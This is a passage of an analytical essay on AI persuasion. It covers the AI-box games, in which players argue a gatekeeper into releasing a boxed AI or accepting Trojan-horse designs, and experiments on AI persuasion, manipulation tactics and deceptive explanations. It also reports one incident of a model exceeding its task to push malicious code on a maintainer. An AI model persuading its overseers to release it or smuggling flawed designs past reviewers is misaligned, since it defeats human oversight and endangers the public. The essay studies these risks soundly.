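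The AI players were no better at forecasting. Tuxedage gave himself a 90% chance of beating Alexei, who put it at 2%, and an 85% chance of beating the anonymous gatekeeper, who put it at under 1%. He lost both games. Even so, both gatekeepers thought afterwards that they had nearly lost, and that he would beat an average person 80% or 90% of the time. Alexei concluded that your inability to think of an argument that would persuade you is a terrible guide to how persuadable you are.

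### How far to trust a win

A win has to be honest to count even as a counterexample, and outsiders usually have only the players' word that it was. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". He deliberately kept the transcripts secret. In a second message titled *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) explained that he did not want everyone reading them and saying they wouldn't have fallen for that.

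pinkgothic's log gave this reasoning a small test, and the first commenter duly wrote that he would never have done what the gatekeeper did. But the same commenter also found the log very convincing evidence that *somebody* would release a real AI, so in his case openness did more for Yudkowsky's argument than secrecy had. (pinkgothic had expected Yudkowsky to object to publication, and learned by email that he didn't.)

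Secrecy also hides flaws that neither player would think to report. Several readers of Datawitch's post pointed out that a gatekeeper might give in partly to make people take AI safety more seriously, or might have agreed privately to say that the AI had won. One suggested that a trusted third party could read the log and answer a few specific questions about this. People have done something similar twice. A third person read the log of Tuxedage's win over SoundLogic and confirmed that the players had kept to the rules, and Alexei did the same for the anonymous game. These checks make it unlikely that the players made the games up, but a log still doesn't show why the gatekeeper let the AI out.

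Every gatekeeper knows that the "AI" is a person at a keyboard and that releasing it will hurt nobody. A sceptic commenting on Datawitch's post asked what a decision made with that knowledge could reveal about someone who believed the danger was real. Such a decision probably reveals something about how people handle arguments under pressure, but little about how they would weigh a real catastrophe.

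The best evidence on this point comes from Carl Shulman, a researcher on risks from AI and the only gatekeeper to lose to Yudkowsky in the high-stakes games. He says he went in intending to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see the methods. He thinks Yudkowsky could not have beaten anyone with a meaningful outside motive to win, whether money or status, and that winning against him made Yudkowsky overconfident about the next two games. The table is loosely consistent with this view. The AI got out in only one of the five games where a release would have cost the gatekeeper hundreds or thousands of dollars, and that game was Shulman's. But five games is a very small sample, Alexei's game had altered rules, and Tuxedage's winnings would have gone to an AI safety charity.

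When another forum user pointed out that the stakes around a real boxed AI would be enormous, Shulman replied that there would be real reasons to release it as well as real reasons not to. This seems right, and it matters for the power plant. A gatekeeper loses nothing by turning down an imaginary cure, but a government that turns down cheap energy has to explain to its voters why their bills are still high. Another participant argued that a game without money is more realistic, provided that the gatekeeper can take the story seriously. A bet pays the gatekeeper to say no even when the arguments are good, whereas nobody pays the recipients of a design to do so.

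Shulman also warned against concluding too much from his defeat. He thought the game provided "a bit of evidence", but not evidence that confinement is useless. He still supported boxing and other limits on what an AI can do, because they seem to require few resources and would work better against an AI that is only modestly superhuman.

Some people think the exercise is silly because the rules let the gatekeeper flatly refuse. A member of another forum said he could type "No" every few minutes for two hours while reading other web pages. Tuxedage's own rules ban such inattention because he found it contrary to the spirit of the game. One reader of Datawitch's post offered to play gatekeeper at odds of ten to one, staking between $10,000 and $100,000 of his own money, and predicted that nobody would accept. An AI player would break even on that bet with a 9% chance of success. By Shulman's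 reasoning, though, staking $10,000 on a refusal makes someone the kind of gatekeeper who wins.

A gatekeeper who refuses to release the AI is still following the same policy as someone who reads an alien message and builds nothing. The AI players' wins suggest that some people abandon this policy after a few hours of argument, even when they would lose nothing by keeping to it. Another reader compared gatekeepers to prison officers, who hear pleas from inmates every day and hardly ever let one out. The comparison is fair for trained staff who work under procedures and alongside colleagues. But a prisoner, unlike a sender offering the design for a power plant, usually has nothing the officers want.

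The game also removes delay as a defence. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player may say that a week has passed and carry on. In real life, a person could sleep on the proposal and ask some clever friends about it. SoundLogic's experience suggests that this would help. A few days after letting Tuxedage out, he no longer endorsed the decision, and described what had happened as a phase that had lasted quite a while. Such a phase is long enough to release an AI or publish a set of plans, but building a power plant would require many people to stay convinced for years.

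The standard reply to all these doubts is that the AI players were only human. Datawitch points out that Ra is smart and charismatic but not excessively so, and that a real AI would have more than an evening. Its keepers would have to resist it full-time for as long as they kept it. It could also look for ways out that don't require anyone's permission, while the human player wins only if the gatekeeper agrees. Datawitch argues that if gatekeepers sometimes lose under such favourable conditions, that is at least weak evidence that a superintelligence would win. Weak evidence seems the right description, because the games contain no superhuman player, and any estimate of how much better one would do has to come from elsewhere. The games are also a poor measure of ordinary persuasion, which controlled experiments on AI persuasion measure far better.

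The sender of a fixed message would also lack most of what the human players relied on. Tuxedage blamed one of his defeats on misreading Alexei's personality and another on a gatekeeper who saw through his plans, and he tried to adapt during both games. The sender of a radio transmission can't judge each reader's personality or adapt to their reactions. But the transmission has far more readers, and they may go over the same text for decades.

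### Accepting a design does not count

Yudkowsky's protocol limits what these games can show about designs supplied by an AI, because the AI player wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily decides to let the AI go. The AI does not win if the gatekeeper accepts "a complex blueprint for a nanomanufacturing device" or gives it a supposedly one-way internet connection, even though Yudkowsky grants that a real AI could obviously use either to get loose.

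The games counted only voluntary release as a win for the AI, which makes sense for settling a bet because it leaves no doubt about who won. But a gatekeeper could accept the AI's plans for a power plant, build ten thousand plants and still win, as long as he never agreed to release the AI. Most of the transcripts are secret, so nobody can tell how many of the winning gatekeepers accepted a design.

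Under another rule, the AI player decides the result of every test, so the gatekeeper can't check anything independently. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say it has provided one, and both must treat the cure as real. The gatekeeper can't object that the cure killed the patients unless the AI player chooses that result. Inspecting the AI's source code can reveal only what the AI player has put there. Yudkowsky justifies the rule by arguing that a sufficiently advanced AI could rewrite its code and disguise its thoughts. That may be true of source code the AI holds, but it is a much bigger assumption that the AI could also hide a flaw in a machine on a test bench. The recipients of a design most need to know whether tests would expose such a flaw.

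Alexei's game reversed this rule. He worried that the AI player could win too easily by making up convenient facts, so he and Tuxedage agreed that the gatekeeper would decide what was true in the story. He held out, and said later that he would have lost under the original rule. This is one game and one player's guess, but it suggests that how persuasive an arguer is depends a good deal on who controls the facts.

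Yudkowsky suggested a version closer to the case of a dangerous design. In it, the AI can also win by tricking the gatekeeper into accepting a "Trojan Horse gift", and a third party reads the chat to decide whether this has happened. He thought it would take much more time than the ordinary game and left it to others. Nobody seems to have published an account of such a game. One LessWrong user played a similar game without a judge, in which he was a disabled AI asking several forum members for help. He noted that a judge might have ruled either way on whether getting unpowered pieces of the AI out of the box counted as an escape, but his gatekeepers were too cautious to let out even the pieces.

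This version would work properly only if the AI player wrote down the hidden flaw beforehand and gave it to the judge, who would otherwise have nothing to check the outcome against. The gatekeeper would also need a real design to examine, such as a short program or a circuit, rather than an assurance that one exists.

One pair of players unintentionally showed what the blueprint rule leaves out. During their game of two hours and twenty minutes, the AI player complained that it was like dealing with a bureaucracy. The gatekeeper would say that the law forbade a certain test, or go to check with a colleague and return with another question, so everything took three times as long. The AI never got out of the box, and the AI player reported a loss. But by then the gatekeeper had given the AI access to the medical databases of 500 American hospitals and round-the-clock video from people's phones,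 and had let it release nanobots of its own design into the atmosphere after the gatekeeper's simulated engineers had checked them.

In the discussion that followed, the AI player agreed that this would amount to an escape in real life, but said it didn't count under Yudkowsky's rules. One commenter thought it would have been easy to build in a small flaw that nobody would notice, such as harm to some bacterium that an ecosystem depends on, because people are bad at foreseeing that sort of damage. He gave the example of the rabbits that settlers brought to Australia. Another thought it absurd that an AI could slip whatever it liked past its operators, given engineers' long experience of analysing blueprints and programs, and argued that a design more complicated than its purpose required would itself be a warning. The game could not settle their disagreement, because the engineers who approved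 the nanobots existed only in the role-play.

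## How persuasive is AI now?

Controlled experiments on AI persuasion are more reliable than the AI-box games, but participants are asked to do much less than release a dangerous AI. In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chat with an AI instructed to persuade them, and rate the statement again. A control group chats with an AI about something unrelated. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, in percentage points.

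### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with some of the best human persuaders they could recruit. They ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations in all, and registered their plans before collecting data. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text, typically for about 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was a person or a machine. The AI persuaders were six leading models instructed to rely on facts and evidence.

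The first human persuaders were 132 crowd workers, people who do paid tasks online. To find more talented persuaders, the researchers held a four-round tournament among 1,154 people and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also hired 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations before the study.

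| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI moved opinions by about 13 points on average. The most persuasive individual among the crowd workers, tournament winners and debaters was a coached debater, who moved opinions by an estimated 9.9 points. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

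The coaching was thorough. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. They came back writing longer messages with more factual claims. Their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. (The 4.1-point lead in the table comes from the coaching experiment alone. By the same method, the debaters had trailed by 6.0 points before coaching.)

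In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more, and people who had talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more. The difference is large in percentage terms, but it is easy to give away part of a pound just received for a survey.

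Most of these effects wore off. In September 2026 the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations about policy. AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The donation effect had disappeared too. A single conversation would probably not keep a power plant's backers convinced until the plant was finished. But they could reread the rationale, and nobody has tested whether repeated exposure sustains the effect.

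### More information or better arguments?

Elite debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds to reply, while the AI wrote 294 words and replied in under a second. To test how much length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI persuaders wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep their messages to roughly the debaters' length. These restrictions reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points, eliminating its lead over the coached debaters. The measured difference between them was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

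So per word, the AI argued about as well as a very good human who had prepared, and it was more persuasive because it fit far more into the same conversation. The restrictions cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points, while their ratings of how well the partner understood them fell by about 7. Across all the groups of humans and AIs, a group's average number of claims predicted its persuasive effect very well.

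The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. Coaching raised the debaters' count by 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of only four or five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many and did no better. Perhaps the debaters chose their claims more carefully. The test also changed length and delay together, so it can't show which mattered more.

More claims could be more persuasive because each adds a little, because a long list is more likely to include the point a particular reader cares about, or because readers take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, and the difference matters for a rationale of several thousand pages. If readers are swayed merely by the number of arguments, a long rationale will persuade them even if nothing in it is relevant to groundwater.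 However, people can read a document at their own pace, so they have more time to think of objections than they would in a chat with a fast partner.

Telling a model to use more facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people, using an information prompt from earlier work by Hackenburg's group. In their first experiment, the prompt made almost no difference overall. It made Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more persuasive, but cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from about 17 points to 13. (These points are changes in the share of people who support a position, so they can't be compared with those in the table.) The models were more persuasive than real campaign advertising. On university fees for illegal immigrants, they raised support by 20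 points, compared with 13.5 for a video advertisement. But the video lasted a minute at most, while a typical chatbot wrote over 600 words, so volume may partly explain this result too.

Evidence on fixed texts is less impressive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions. Texts that GPT-4 had tailored to each reader changed attitudes no more than neutral texts did. Training a much smaller model on persuasive arguments made its texts more persuasive by 0.30 standard deviations, which is usually considered a small effect. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so a current model might well do better. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that any fluent text from an AI will persuade.

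### Why accuracy fell as persuasion rose

The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues that compared conversation with a 200-word text mainly examined what makes AI persuasive, across 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Larger models were only modestly more persuasive. The researchers estimated that using ten times as much computing power in training adds about 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training that shapes how a finished model responds, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that were the same size but had different post-training differed by 3.5 points.

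Small models could be made more persuasive with modest resources. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind most. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o.

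Instructions also affected how persuasive the model was. A model told to supply facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as it could. Two techniques that campaigners favour did worse than this basic instruction: moral reframing, which means arguing from the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

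Many of the changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The researchers used an AI with web search to check 466,769 claims, after confirming that its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But the instruction to use facts lowered accuracy from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o, and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in one experiment. In the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the AI made 22 claims per conversation, compared with an average of about 6, and nearly 30% were inaccurate, compared with 16%.

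The evidence suggests that the models' false claims were mostly a by-product of their attempts to persuade, not what persuaded people. Among conversations with the same total number of claims, those with more false claims were no more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it persuaded people no better, but this is a weak test because its share of false claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. A plausible explanation for the errors is that a model that has to produce many supporting facts runs short of true ones.

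Persuasion and accuracy do not always trade off. Among models with the same post-training, the larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. Training on transcripts of successful conversations raised accuracy by about 5 points and left persuasion unchanged.

In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, participants were poor at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. True and false claims were also about equally associated with persuasion. The sender of a power-plant rationale therefore has little need for false statements, because true facts should persuade lay readers just as well if enough of them favour the plant.

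### How often models manipulate, and how well it works

These studies measured persuasion of all kinds, but Akbulut and colleagues looked for manipulation in particular. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants discussed a public policy, some divided an imaginary sum ($1,000 in the American version) between a safe fund and a risky one, and some chose between two fictional food supplements.

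One group talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. A second group talked to the same model with the same kind of hidden goal, but with instructions not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A third group read a set of one-sided cards, so the experiments compared a one-sided AI with one-sided fixed text.

The researchers counted uses of eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, invented urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. They did this only for the policy conversations, where the model used at least one tactic in 30.3% of its replies when it was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not.

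More manipulation often didn't make the AI more persuasive. On policy, both versions of the AI changed people's minds more than the cards did, but the two versions didn't differ significantly from each other. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were, if anything, less successful, while those that maligned other groups or cast doubt on the person's surroundings were more successful. These are only correlations, and the model may have turned to fear and guilt when it was already failing. Telling the AI to manipulate did make a difference in some tests, such as getting people to switch supplements.

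AI had its strongest effects in finance and its weakest in health. In health, conversations with the version not told to manipulate strengthened people's existing preferences less effectively than the short, fixed text on the cards. The health cards imitated reviews by ordinary users, which may have made them unusually convincing, and the model's safety training may have made it more cautious on medical topics. Indian participants differed from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, so these results may not apply to a committee of engineers.

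The list of tactics doesn't include leaving out an inconvenient fact, and that gap matters for designs. A calm rationale that never mentioned groundwater would count as free of manipulation, so the low rate of 8.8% is weak evidence that an AI's explanations are fair.

Flattery seems to persuade no better than fear. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people talked aloud with an AI about feminism. The AI accommodated and flattered almost everyone, which affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with changes in their opinions.

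Models also use persuasive techniques when nobody has asked them to persuade. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated 6,000 conversations and found at least one such technique in 7,654 of the 7,657 replies they analysed. The most common was an appeal to logic, which any decent explanation contains, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. It still suggests that an AI asked only for a design will usually also give reasons to build it.

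### From opinions to actions

Changing people's opinions does not always change what they do. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether AI can get people to act, in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could go to a separate website and sign a real petition with their name and email address. Only those who completed every step counted as having signed. The AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. It also increased donations slightly.

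Changes in attitude did not predict changes in behaviour. In the first experiment, which tested 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the combinations that most increased support for a petition did not get the most signatures (the correlation was 0.05). The second experiment compared eight strategies and gave a similar result. Supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, though it still added 16 points. A mixture of all the strategies added almost 24 points.

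The evidence that opinion and action are unconnected is weaker than it may seem. The correlations compare a small number of conditions rather than individual people, and all eight strategies had fairly similar effects on signatures, which leaves little variation for attitudes to predict. But the results show that ranking AI persuaders by their effect on opinion could give a badly wrong order for their effect on behaviour.

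In the same experiments, attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. People given a power-plant design would resemble the second group, since they already want cheap energy and the rationale only has to get them to act. But building a plant costs far more than signing a petition, and nobody has shown a similar effect for expensive decisions.

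### Outside paid experiments

If AI is this persuasive, we should see its influence in the world. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that political campaigns and intelligence agencies all have access to these models, but finds no evidence that AI persuasion is working for them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks that AI probably doesn't yet out-persuade professionals outside the lab, but stresses that this is hard to know.

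The best evidence on this question comes from a field experiment in the second half of 2026. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. This moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation with a different group at the end of the study moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much.

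One reason is that the subject seldom came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, only 60% of users in the hidden-persuasion group saw a mention of basic income. But even if the whole effect came from those users, it would average less than 0.06 standard deviations among them. The mentions were probably also too brief.

This is reassuring about elections, but less so about designs. Velez and colleagues' chatbot had trouble reaching people with its argument. Astronomers who had spent years decoding a message would read every page of it, and an engineer who asked an AI for a design would want the explanation. They are closer to the participants in the openly persuasive conversation, except that those participants had no particular reason to want what the AI was offering.

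Other recent experiments suggest that readers' attitude to the source matters. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters of taste, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Every reply came from an AI, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in convincing a machine. Readers may also see no point in arguing with a sender who can't hear them, though they could still argue with one another.

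Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a warning reduced the change in participants' opinions by 48%. They told some of their 3,208 participants that language models can have instructions to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. Also telling people which side the AI would argue had no detectable further benefit. The experiments did not test whether the warning made people better at telling good arguments from bad ones. This matters because a reader who discounts everything will also reject a safe design.

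### How close this comes to a decision to build

In all these experiments, members of the public gave opinions or made small commitments after minutes of contact with an AI. None of the experiments asked experts to decide whether to build a device. Most of the topics were ones like the minimum wage, where people disagree partly over values and no measurement would settle the question. By contrast, physicists can test much of the rationale for a power plant, and a sender whose figures fail the test loses more credibility than a canvasser who makes a weak argument.

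The results probably apply better to the parts of a rationale that nobody can test, such as whether a five-year trial is long enough or how much risk to groundwater is acceptable in exchange for cheap power. These are much more like policy questions than physics problems.

Knowledge gives some protection, but the experiments found only a small effect. In the experiment comparing AI with human persuaders, AI's lead was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. The second group were ordinary people who felt better informed than average, not specialists with months to study the question.

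It is also hard to tell how an average shift of 13 points would affect a yes-or-no vote. It could tip an undecided committee member but would not change the vote of one who was firmly opposed. The participants in these experiments made up their minds alone, whereas committees discuss things before they vote, so one member who notices a flaw can undo the effect on everyone else, or one enthusiast can spread it.

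At least one real incident has come closer to the case. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports that, during a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026, a model went beyond its task and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source software project to accept malicious code. Much like the recipients of a design, the maintainer had to judge a technical product that came with an explanation from the AI that had made it. We can't tell from one incident how often such an attempt would succeed. That requires experiments in which the researchers know which answers are wrong, such as the one in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), where human and AI advisers argued for correct and incorrect answers.

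## Do explanations make people accept wrong answers?

Experiments on AI advice resemble the power plant case more closely than experiments on political opinions do, because the researchers know whether each of the AI's answers is right. Participants decide a question with an AI's answer in front of them, and some also see an explanation of that answer. The answer corresponds to the plant's design, and the explanation to the rationale for it.

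*Reliance* is how often people follow the AI's answer, and *overreliance* is following it when it is wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that taking advice well means following good advice and ignoring bad advice. An explanation that only makes people agree more often leads them to follow more bad advice as well as more good advice. To help in both cases, it has to make good advice easier to tell from bad.

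### False verdicts on the news

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 589 Americans each rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then called each headline true or false, and was wrong about half the time. Participants could then revise their ratings. About half of them saw only the AI's verdict, and the rest also saw a sentence or two of reasons.

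The researchers generated the reasons by prompting GPT-3, an early language model, to complete "This is true because" or "This is false because" regardless of the facts. In one false headline, Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". GPT-3 called the headline true and described a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh.

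A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding an explanation increased these shifts by 0.32 and 0.72 points, so the verdict accounted for about 70% of the total effect. Participants also changed their ratings more after misleading explanations than after honest ones. Danry and colleagues suggest this is because false claims are more novel and emotional, but there may be a simpler reason, which is that people who start out mostly right can move their ratings further away from the truth than towards it.

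The 2024 preprint *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* also checked whether each explanation was logically valid, meaning that the verdict would follow if the explanation were true. Participants believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the misleading explanation was invalid, which is about as much as an explanation added on average. For true headlines, validity made no clear difference. These results suggest that people have some protection against careless arguments. But a superior intelligence would presumably commit few fallacies, and a valid argument can still start from a false premise or omit a relevant fact, such as the by-product.

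Skill at reasoning did not significantly protect people. The researchers measured it with three questions from the cognitive reflection test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Such a short test could have missed a modest benefit. People who trusted AI more were more affected by verdicts without explanations, but adding an explanation had no greater effect on them than on anyone else. In the preprint, participants who called themselves knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines slightly more after a misleading explanation. They rated their knowledge after rating the headline, so the explanation may have made them feel knowledgeable.

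The preprint's second experiment, on trivia, needs more caution. Its table of examples lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. All the results above come from the headline experiment.

### More reliance but no more accuracy

Danry and colleagues deliberately produced arguments for wrong answers, whereas Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had GPT-4o explain its own predictions, which were right between two thirds and three quarters of the time. Their 320 participants read short profiles of real people and judged either whether someone earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a class. One group saw only the prediction. The others also saw a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely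 persuasive explanation, all of similar length. Participants learned the right answer after every decision.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, although the researchers had expected more persuasive explanations to lower it. Reliance rose with explanations, but only the neutral ones raised it significantly above the level for a prediction alone. The extremely persuasive explanations, some of which used exaggerated or manipulative language, had less effect. Persuasive language may therefore not make a rationale for a power plant any more effective.

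Marusich and colleagues then looked at right and wrong predictions separately, an analysis they had not planned in advance. People who saw only predictions followed the right ones more often than the wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart. Explanations weakened this ability by increasing reliance on wrong predictions as much as on right ones, and in some cases more. About 30% of participants who saw a bare prediction or a neutral explanation did better than the AI, compared with about 23% of those who saw either kind of persuasive explanation, though this difference could be due to chance.

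People can follow a mostly accurate AI more often without becoming more accurate. Suppose they make 100 yes-or-no decisions, and the AI is right in 70. They decide correctly whenever they reject one of its 30 wrong answers.

| | Right answers followed (of 70) | Wrong answers followed (of 30) | Total followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 56 | 15 | 71 | 56 + 15 = 71 |
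| Answer with explanation | 60 | 19 | 79 | 60 + 11 = 71 |

The explanation gets people to accept four more right answers and four more wrong ones, so their accuracy doesn't change. More generally, if the AI is right a share *p* of the time, and the explanation makes people *r* points more likely to follow a right answer and *w* points more likely to follow a wrong one, accuracy changes by *pr* − (1 − *p*)*w* points. If *p* is 0.7 and *r* and *w* are both 5, accuracy improves by 2 points. An experiment with 80 people per group, like this one, could easily miss a gain of that size.

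Average accuracy also counts all mistakes as equally harmful. If each decision in the table were about whether to build a machine, the explanation would lead to four more good machines and four more bad ones. The harm would outweigh the benefit if one bad machine could ruin a region's groundwater.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern with 308 people and factual questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with the AI's right answers from 67% to 78%, and with its wrong answers from 78% to 83%. Agreement with wrong answers started higher because the researchers had picked questions where the wrong answer sounded more plausible than the right one. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so by the formula, accuracy rose by about 3 points. Explanations also made people more confident and less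 likely to ask a follow-up question. When the AI's answer was right, the average likelihood of asking one fell from 71% to 28%. A committee that stops asking questions after reading a rationale might never ask about groundwater.

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) found a similar pattern in self-reported trust. Among its 205 participants, those who relied on the explanation trusted wrong answers about as much as right ones. Every answer came with an explanation, so the study doesn't show whether people would have trusted the wrong answers less without one.

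Several lines of evidence that point to the same conclusion can also win agreement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants could see what the AI had concluded from each. These participants followed the advice more when the two conclusions agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether they agreed or not. Seeing the two conclusions disagree did not change what people did. A rationale might likewise offer a physical derivation, a cost analysis and a safety case that all favour the power plant. Since one author wrote all three, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between three independent experts.

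In the same experiment, ordinary written explanations did make people's decisions more accurate. But they worked much as the separate conclusions did, by getting people to follow the AI more whether or not it was right, which usually helps when the AI is right 75% of the time. Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further.

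### Do experts do better?

Engineers assessing a power plant would know far more about their subject than these participants knew about theirs. Most of the evidence on experts comes from medicine.

Experts can depend heavily on an AI they have learned to trust. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten ratings were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were right 80% of the time when the rating was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The procedure resembles the plot of *Species*, in which people trust the DNA that aliens send because the aliens' fuel recipe worked. The experiment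 measured reliance on a trusted system, not the effect of explanations.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations would protect clinicians from a biased AI. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read nine case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without.

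A standard AI with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 points. A systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reduce the harm. These explanations were images rather than arguments, so the experiment shows that explanations can fail to alert experts to an AI's errors, but it provides little evidence about whether they can persuade experts to accept wrong answers. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons gained about as little from images of this kind. They read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and an explanatory image. The last increase was not statistically significant.

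Written explanations seem to have a larger effect. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases. Those who read step-by-step reasoning by GPT-4 were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation.

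Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the AI's errors, but their detailed figures support a weaker claim. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed it in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 30.6% with the standard output, so the reasoning neither made wrong diagnoses more persuasive nor helped radiologists spot them. Part of the benefit came from GPT-4 itself, which was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it did not. The benefit remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but it was no longer significant in an analysis limited to cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, although those cases left less room for a difference.

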